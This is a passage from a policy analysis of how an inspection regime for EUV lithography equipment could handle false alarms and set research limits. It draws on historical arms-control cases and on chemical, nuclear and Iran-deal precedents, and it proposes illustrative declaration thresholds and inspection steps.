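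China's Foreign Ministry demanded an apology and compensation the same day. Washington refused to apologize because, it said, it had acted in good faith.

The false alarm delayed the *Yinhe* and angered some customers, but the loss of trust probably mattered more. When negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in January 1994, China opposed letting a country's own intelligence trigger an inspection. The incident can't explain this position by itself, because China had other reasons, such as protecting its military sites. But the incident gave Chinese diplomats an example that nobody could dispute.

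### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor, between magnitude 3 and 4, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test ban treaty less than a year earlier. US satellites had also detected activity at the test site around that time. American officials suspected a secret test and asked Moscow to explain, and newspapers reported their suspicion before the end of the month.

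Seismologists then placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. They could also compare its pressure waves with its shear waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and makes strong pressure waves, while rock sliding along a fault in an earthquake makes strong shear waves. In October 1997 the seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim argued in *Nature* that the record fitted an earthquake. A second, weaker tremor had followed within hours, as often happens after earthquakes.

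The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the case. In early November the agency accepted that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, though it wouldn't say for certain that the tremor was an earthquake.

Analysts had thought the two signs confirmed each other only because they assumed both came from the same place. An analyst could make the same mistake by combining a suspicious purchase at one EUV laboratory with a suspicious building at another.

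The cost was mostly political, since no inspectors traveled and no ship stopped. Opponents of the treaty could argue that the United States had struggled for weeks to tell an earthquake from a bomb. Supporters could answer that seismologists had found and explained a tremor weaker than one a one-kiloton explosion would cause. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, but there is no good evidence that this episode decided any votes.

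### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence had found a huge excavation in North Korea. Analysts suspected the tunnels, at Kumchang-ri, would hold a nuclear reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

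North Korea denied it and reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans look. The United States refused to pay. The two sides agreed on access in March 1999, along with American help for a potato-growing project, and Washington also sent several hundred thousand tons of food. US officials insisted that the food was humanitarian aid, but North Korea could reasonably have concluded that a suspicious excavation could bring it aid.

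An American team visited that May and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. In June the State Department concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and was unsuitable for a reactor. It said North Korea could convert the tunnels for extracting plutonium, but only with substantial alterations. Inspectors found nothing new on a second visit in May 2000.

The first visit came nine months after the newspaper report. The inspectors could establish what was in the tunnels in May 1999, but not what North Korea had originally wanted them for. The US Congress had made some of the fuel oil funding conditional on progress over the site, so the suspicion put the agreement at risk.

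North Korea did have another route to a bomb. In 2002 the United States accused it of a secret program to enrich uranium, which the CIA thought had begun about two years earlier, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. The alarm over the Kumchang-ri site was false, but the broader suspicion about the country was justified. Inspectors who cleared an EUV laboratory would likewise have to consider that the country might have a production program elsewhere.

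### How long an alarm lasts

The time needed to resolve these cases depended largely on who controlled the evidence.

| Alarm | What could settle it | Who controlled that | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a plant in Xiong'an | Identity of the building | Its designers, who were happy to talk | About 5 days |
| *Yinhe* | The cargo | China, then Saudi Arabia as host | About 6 weeks |
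| Novaya Zemlya | Seismic records | Stations in several countries | About 11 weeks |
| Kumchang-ri | The tunnels | North Korea | About 10 months |
| ASML machine in China | US intelligence, and any parts in China | The United States and China | Unresolved |

A suspected scanner in a closed building would probably be most like the Kumchang-ri case, because only the host state could grant access. It would be worse in one respect, because a state could remove a set of mirrors during nine months of negotiation much more easily than it could fill in a tunnel.

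### What false alarms would do to an EUV regime

False alarms would first use up inspectors' time. If inspectors ran the screen of 200 research sites described earlier every year, it would raise about ten false alarms annually, and an inspectorate with 12 visits a year would have only two left for anything else. These numbers are invented. False alarms would also take up diplomats' time, because negotiating a visit can take far longer than making it, as it did in the real case of Kumchang-ri.

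False alarms could also provoke retaliation. None of the three precedents led to a demand to inspect American sites in return, perhaps because no agreement in force gave China, Russia or North Korea the right to demand one. An EUV agreement probably would give members that right. If each groundless visit provoked another with probability $r$, the total number of visits per original alarm would be

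$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ were one half, ten false alarms would lead to 20 visits, well beyond the inspectorate's capacity. This is an inference, and $r$ might be close to zero between governments on good terms.

That false alarms would expose trade secrets is also an inference, but a plausible one. To show that it isn't building a scanner, a laboratory might have to reveal a resist recipe or the design of a customer's mirror. ASML's presentation is a mild example, since the company defended itself by explaining how it tracks its customers' machines. A government could even accuse a foreign laboratory in order to see inside it.

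There is better evidence that false alarms damage trust in the accuser. China treated the *Yinhe* incident as proof that American intelligence was unreliable. In the earlier informant example, a report of full-field optics and scanning stages had a likelihood ratio of 17 because the informant made that claim about only 2% of sites that lacked them. If past mistakes convinced other governments that the true figure was 10%, they would put the ratio at about 4. For a site that the screen had flagged, the report would raise their odds to 1 to 27 instead of about 1 to 6.5. Even if the informant were as reliable as ever, the accusing government would need much more evidence to persuade them.

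Members may also become reluctant to report the next sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another. No member used this right in the first 25 years, although members accused one another of violations. They may have feared being wrong in public, but fear of retaliation or a preference for quiet diplomacy could also explain it. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, if embarrassed analysts in an EUV regime raised their threshold to flag 1% of research sites instead of 5%, they would catch 73% of production programs instead of 90%.

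Researchers might leave the field or stop talking about ordinary work. The Tsinghua team's refusal to give interviews is direct, small-scale evidence of the second. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to several failed prosecutions of academics, is a larger example. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities near the end of the program, and roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Prosecution is much more frightening than a visit from inspectors, so the effect on EUV researchers would presumably be smaller. It could still do real harm in a field with a few dozen known sites, because analysts depend on open publications to learn what normal research looks like.

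### Why a regime should expect some

Despite these costs, an inspectorate should not aim for zero false alarms, because a regime without any is probably missing violations. If a screen flags 5% of research sites, the chance that it flags none of 200 is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. An inspectorate that reported no false alarms among 200 sites would almost certainly be using a much stricter threshold than it claimed, or not screening all the sites. To have even a 50% chance of no false alarms in one screening, it would have to flag no more than 0.35% of research sites. In the same model, it would then catch only about 59% of production programs.

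A false alarm that inspectors resolve can also build confidence. Suppose they visit every flagged site and find no full-field optics or scanning stages anywhere. If a hidden program existed, the screen would have missed it 10% of the time, and the visits would have missed it in another 18% of cases, because a fifth of flagged programs would not yet have this equipment. The chance that there is a program somewhere therefore falls from 10% to

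$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.28}{0.1 \times 0.28 + 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

Governments that had made the visits would have a better reason to stay in the agreement than governments that had never looked.

The individual laboratories would benefit less. A flagged site starts at odds of 1 to 111, and a clean visit of this kind lowers them to about 1 to 550. That would still leave an innocent laboratory under more suspicion than a site that was never flagged, whose odds are 1 to 2,000. To return a flagged laboratory to those odds, the inspection would have to miss no more than 1 program in 18.

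## Rules that let research continue and keep alarms few

Many false alarms would not occur if laboratories declared their equipment in advance and governments agreed on how much of it counts as research. Existing agreements set such limits for chemists who make small amounts of nerve agent and physicists who work on enriching uranium.

### Grams and liters

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, those in its Schedule 1, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection (testing gas masks, for example). The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) limits each country to holding 1 tonne of these agents at any time and acquiring 1 tonne a year. A site's duties depend on how much it makes.

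| Site | Most it may make in a year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory working on research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g | None |
| Approved facility for the same purposes | 10 kg | Yes |
| One approved facility for protective work | 10 kg | Yes |
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | The national limit of 1 tonne | Yes, with limits on equipment |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and vessels larger than 5 liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total. The production line can't be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit, which is much easier than checking output, which they have to work out from records and instruments. But the vessel limits alone don't cap yearly output, because they don't restrict the number of batches.

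The text also has gaps. Vessels of 5 liters or less don't count toward the 500 liters, so a facility could have any number of them. A country could also spread its work over laboratories that each make just under 100 g, without declaring any of them. It would need about 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne, so the exemption might help a state practice making an agent but would hardly help it build a stockpile.

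The country must declare a new facility, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before operations begin. It must give the same notice of planned changes.

### Research by topic

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, sorts research by subject. Countries adopt it in addition to their basic inspection agreements, which already cover nuclear material. Article 2.a.(i) requires a state to describe, and give the location of, any nuclear fuel cycle research that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, even if no nuclear material is involved. For other fuel cycle research, such as a private company's, the state need only make a reasonable effort to report work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of radioactive waste.

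Article 18.a defines this research as work on developing a process or system for enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and a few other activities. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and medical and agricultural applications, among other things. A physicist who measures how uranium vapor absorbs light might therefore have nothing to declare, but a colleague who uses the measurements to design a separator would have to declare that work.

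The obvious way to evade this rule is to describe the second project as the first. No measurement can show which description is right, and even honest people could disagree. For instance, the Princeton work on tin plasmas is both basic science and support for lithography.

The protocol partly makes up for this by also covering hardware, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, that a secret program would need even if it described its research as basic. States must declare the location and scale of the activities listed in the protocol's first annex, which include making rotor tubes and nuclear-grade graphite. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), explains that the drafters chose these activities to cover key chokepoints of the fuel cycle.

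The second annex, on exports, exempts reactors designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year. According to a note, the exemption isn't meant for a reactor that its owner could reasonably modify to make significantly more. This principle is useful for EUV equipment because a small change in an aperture or a laser can make a tool look weaker than it is.

### Centrifuges by type, number and place

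The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set separate research limits for each type of centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Plants connect many centrifuges in groups called cascades. *Annex I* of the deal, as published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, allowed Iran to run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its main plant. For ten years it could test only four newer types with uranium, and in far smaller numbers, such as a single IR-5 and a cascade of up to ten IR-4s. It had to wait eight and a half years before it could start testing groups of up to 30 IR-6s or IR-8s.

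Iran also had to recombine the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades through welded pipes. Its researchers could then measure how well the machines worked without keeping any of the enriched uranium, and inspectors could check the welds. Iran had to run all tests with uranium at one pilot plant.

Universities could keep modeling new centrifuges on computers. But during the first ten years, Iran had to present the project to a commission of the deal's members and get its approval before building a prototype for mechanical testing.

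These limits did not stop Iran from learning. A team can learn from ten centrifuges much of what it needs to know to build a thousand, and welding the pipes only keeps the uranium in. Iran could also have evaded the limits by making centrifuges in a secret workshop. To prevent that, the deal had inspectors number and count all rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years and monitor the machines that made them.

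The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. Most of the limits were numerical, so inspectors could report exactly which ones Iran had broken.

### South Korea's 200 milligrams

South Korea's case shows how inspectors treated small, undeclared experiments that turned out not to be part of a weapons program. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz 2004) traces the country's research on separating isotopes with lasers to the early 1980s and describes its aims as industrial, medical and civilian nuclear uses. In the method used in the experiments, a laser electrically charges atoms of one isotope in a metal vapor so that a charged plate can collect them. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute originally meant to separate gadolinium, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*.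 In 2000 they used the method on uranium.

They made about 200 mg of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). On average, 10.2% of it was uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. That is about 20 mg, less than a millionth of the 25 kg that the IAEA uses as a rough measure of what one bomb requires. But the enrichment peaked at 77%, and weapons usually use 80% to 90%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). A reader who saw only the peak figure would have been badly misled, just as a reader would be who saw only the watts at the plasma and not the lower figure at the intermediate focus.

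The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It let inspectors in during March 2004, after its Additional Protocol had taken effect, but didn't allow them to take samples and still said the laser program used no nuclear material. On 23 August it submitted its first declaration under the protocol and admitted the experiments. The government said it had learned of them only that June.

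Inspectors arrived a week later. Over three trips, they interviewed scientists, examined records, took samples and put seals on the dismantled equipment. Their computer model of the experiment matched the enrichment levels that South Korea had reported. But they couldn't confirm South Korea's statement that it had made about 154 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s, because the laboratories that made it no longer existed.

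In 1997, samples from a research reactor in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. South Korea did not explain them until March 2004, when it admitted that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment in 1982.

On 26 November 2004, 95 days after the declaration, the IAEA's board called the failure to report these activities a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

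An EUV inspectorate could follow the board in treating a failure to report separately from a finding about the program's purpose. Otherwise, inspectors who found an undeclared source would have to either ignore the breach or accuse the laboratory of something much worse. Detecting a past violation would be harder than in the Korean case, where two particles of plutonium could still be found 15 years after the experiment. A scanner leaves no such trace. Tin proves little, and once someone has removed the mirrors, an inspector would find little else except bolt holes.

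### An illustrative scheme for EUV

None of the proposed AI chip agreements sets rules for EUV research. The scheme below is an illustration assembled from the precedents, and its numbers are assumptions that people who build these instruments would need to test.

An owner would declare any installation that makes at least 1 W of EUV light at the source or projects a mask pattern onto resist. For a synchrotron, the threshold would apply to the power leaving the beamline. The Swiss interference beamline, at 11 milliwatts, and the laser in Jena, at 3 microwatts, would be exempt, much as a chemist who makes less than 100 g is. Langdao Silex would have to declare its source, and Berkeley would have to declare its micro-exposure tool because it projects mask patterns. An owner could try to evade the rule by running many 0.9 W sources, but delivering 10 W to the intermediate focus would take 56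 of them if a fifth of the light reached it.

Declared installations could operate freely if any projection optics printed a field no longer than 1 mm on either side and any source delivered no more than 10 W at the intermediate focus. Work above either limit would still be legal, but the owner would have to give notice and accept regular monitoring. imec could therefore keep its ASML scanners, and companies could go on developing stronger sources. Scher and colleagues use a similar three-tier structure for AI training runs, though their top tier is a ban.

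The field ceiling does most of the work. If a tool prints fields of area $f$ one at a time and needs $t_s$ seconds to move between them, then covering an area $A$ takes at least

$$t = \frac{A}{f}\,t_s$$

however strong the light. With fields of 1 mm², the 96 full fields on a wafer require 82,368 exposures. At half a second each, one layer takes 11.4 hours, and a chip with 20 EUV layers keeps the tool busy for nine and a half days per wafer. Stages as fast as ASML's might cut that to about two days, but the owner would still have to join hundreds of tiny fields into each large chip.

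The field ceiling has to limit length instead of area. A strip 26 mm long and 0.03 mm wide covers less than 1 mm², yet it could print a full field if the mask and wafer moved through it. Moving stages could also print stripes 33 mm long through a field only 1 mm wide, cutting the exposures to about 2,500 passes. The scheme would therefore require owners to give notice 180 days before combining EUV projection optics with stages that scan mask and wafer in sync, or before installing optics above the field ceiling. Notice would be due when they ordered the parts if that came earlier. As in the Iran deal, design work on a computer would need no permission.

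The 10 W ceiling is a backup. It allows inspection sources that produce up to about 50 W at the plasma, but a complete scanner could still expose around 11 wafers an hour with that much light.

| Rule | Threshold | Simple measurement | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 1 W at the source, or any projected mask pattern | Calibrated detector near the source | Not declaring, or many small sources |
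| Field ceiling | 1 mm on either side | Expose a blank wafer through an open mask and measure the printed patch | An aperture that narrows the field for the visit |
| Power ceiling | 10 W at the intermediate focus | Detector there for an hour, compared with the laser's rated power | Turning the source down |
| Notice | 180 days before installing larger optics or combining EUV optics with scanning stages | Watch whether the mask and wafer move together | Keeping the parts in separate buildings |
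| Component register | Makers of large EUV mirrors and vacuum scanning stages | Count serial numbers | A secret workshop |

A host could fake several of these measurements, so inspectors would follow the reactor note and ask what the equipment could do after a modest change. They would want an explanation for a 20 kW laser next to a 5 W source, or for large mirrors behind a small aperture. They could also check the mask with just a ruler. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask pattern for a full field measures 104 by 132 mm, and a scanner's mask stage has to travel at least 132 mm. A mask microscope's stage may have to travel just as far to see the whole mask, but the microscope has no wafer stage moving in step with it.

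The numbers belong in an annex that members can change without renegotiating the agreement. The IAEA's board can amend the Additional Protocol's annexes on the advice of experts, and changes take effect after four months. If researchers learn to print arbitrary patterns with crossed beams, as the Brookhaven group hopes to, a rule about projection optics would soon be outdated.

### From a question to an inspection

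When something about a site doesn't fit its declaration, the inspectorate should begin with the least intrusive step that might explain it. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must normally let a state clarify an inconsistency before the agency requests access. It can request access first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it can't draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to reply.

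| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Misread figures, mistaken addresses, ordinary reasons for a purchase | Whether the answer is true | What caught the inspectorate's attention |
| Documents | Laser power, optical design, who ordered the parts | Forged or missing papers | Suppliers, customers and budgets |
| Visit | What the building is and what stands in the rooms shown | Closed rooms and the insides of chambers | The layout and the equipment |
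| Inspection under managed access | Power, field size and stage motion | Parts kept elsewhere, and future plans | Some performance figures |

Suppose the screen flags ten research sites a year, as before. If each of the two written steps clears 60% of the research sites that reach it, inspectors would have to visit only one or two a year. But if each step also wrongly clears 5% of the production programs that reach it, the two together would miss about 10% of them.

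Inspectors could use some of the visits they save to make up for this. With 12 visits a year, they would have about ten left for sites chosen at random from the 200. Each site would then have a 5% chance of a surprise visit in any year and a 34% chance of at least one over eight years.

Under managed access, the host may hide secrets that are irrelevant to the inspection. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows such arrangements to protect commercial information, provided that inspectors can still obtain credible assurance that there is no undeclared activity. In an EUV laboratory, the host could cover resist bottles, computer screens and customers' masks. Inspectors could bring their own coated wafer and open mask, so the test exposure would reveal nothing about anyone's chip. The host would still have to let inspectors see the size of the printed field and the movement of the stages.

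Speed matters more here than in nuclear inspections. Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access to an undeclared site could last 24 days: 14 between Iran and the IAEA, 7 in the deal's commission, and 3 for Iran to comply. A team could remove a scanner in that time, and the annex set no deadline for Iran to answer the IAEA's initial question. Five of the commission's eight members could decide what Iran had to do, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block access together. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, on which Scher and colleagues model theirs, offer a partial remedy by letting inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site while the two sides negotiate access.

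The written steps should also stay confidential. A laboratory loses a few days of work by answering a private question satisfactorily, but it may lose its partners if it has to answer questions from a newspaper. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to tell a state the result of an inquiry within 30 days of establishing it, and laboratories would want the same promise.

### One university source

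In a hypothetical case, a university that declared a 5 W tin source for resist tests two years ago now announces a "40 W EUV lithography source". Purchase records show a robot for 300 mm wafers, a chipmaker pays for part of the work, and the group hasn't published for a year. The screen flags the site, and given that flag, the odds of a production program are 1 to 111.

The inspectorate asks where the university measured the 40 W. The university replies that it measured it at the plasma, after buying a larger laser, and that about 8 W reaches the intermediate focus. That is slightly below the ceiling. The university also says the robot is for the chipmaker's test wafers. The answer is plausible, but it shows that the university failed to update its declaration.

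The university's documents support part of its account. The order is for a 2 kW laser, which would produce 40 W at the plasma at a conversion efficiency of 2%. The documents also show that the university has bought a pair of projection mirrors. The supplier lists a field of 0.5 by 0.5 mm, but the chipmaker has blacked out the optical design. If production programs fail to clear themselves 95% of the time at each written step, and research sites 40% of the time, the odds that this is a production program have now risen to about 1 to 20.

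Visiting inspectors see the source and an exposure chamber, but the chipmaker won't let anyone look inside the chamber. They return under managed access. The chipmaker covers its resists and a mask, and the inspectors measure 7 W at the intermediate focus over an hour. Their own wafer comes out with patches half a millimeter wide. They check that no aperture is narrowing the field and that the mask stays still during the exposure.

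The university has a micro-exposure tool. The inspectorate records a late declaration and makes no finding of a scanner program.

By the earlier estimate, a fifth of production programs wouldn't yet have full-field optics and scanning stages, so a clean inspection lowers the odds only to about 1 to 100, still above the example threshold of 1 to 150 for a visit. The inspectorate could return the following year or check the component register to see whether anyone had sold the university larger mirrors. Checking the register would be cheaper and less irritating for everyone.

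### Objections

Because the ceilings are public, a cheat knows exactly where to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same problem. The danger depends on how much a cheat can achieve below the ceiling, and a stepping tool with a 1 mm field could finish only about three wafers a month. The more serious worry is that a team could spend years perfecting a 9 W source in full compliance and then buy a bigger laser. Lower ceilings would reduce this risk but also catch more inspection companies. The inspectorate can still keep its screening criteria secret and ask why a group has stayed at 9 W for so long.

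Declarations would also burden small laboratories, which have no staff for treaty paperwork. If all 200 sites in the example had to declare and each took three working days a year to do it, the total would be 600 days, or roughly a year's work for three people. That seems a smaller burden than even a few false alarms, and the 1 W threshold would exempt most synchrotron beamlines. An exempt laboratory could still choose to declare, which might save it from a visit later.

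Badly designed rules can do harm, so members need a way to fix them. The Chemical Weapons Convention originally required 30 days' notice before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical to another country, including tiny amounts of the toxin saxitoxin for medical tests. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a change, effective 31 October 1999, that allows notice at the time of transfer for medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 mg or less. EUV researchers would very likely run into a similar problem within a year or two.

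The hardest objection to answer is that countries with ASML machines would face lighter duties than countries without them. A laboratory in Taiwan or the United States could point to ASML's delivery records, while a Chinese laboratory would have to explain every large mirror. Nuclear rules are an uncomfortable precedent, because states with nuclear weapons accept only the parts of the Additional Protocol they choose. The UK's version, for example, covers fuel-cycle research only if it is for, with or relevant to a country without such weapons.

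An inspectorate can also apply the same rules unequally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the agency treated South Korea more gently than Iran, although both had hidden enrichment work and misled inspectors. South Korea's experiments were far smaller, and it cooperated after admitting them, so the difference was at least partly justified. But an EUV inspectorate would be more convincing if it published in advance how much weight it gives to a late confession or a small quantity.

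The scheme can avoid some of the inequality by attaching duties to equipment rather than countries. ASML's development laboratories and the makers of its mirrors would then have to declare their light sources, give notice of new scanners and admit inspectors, so the Netherlands and Germany might have more paperwork than China. Other members could also offer researchers in countries without scanners time on machines elsewhere, much as the Iran deal promised help with rebuilding a research reactor within agreed limits.

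Countries with the same duties would still be in different positions. A country that already has ASML's machines could use them to make its permitted share of chips, while a country without them would need permission to build its own. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the agreement divides up production, not on what countries declare. A government that considers the division unfair will have a reason to hide a scanner, however sensible the research rules are.
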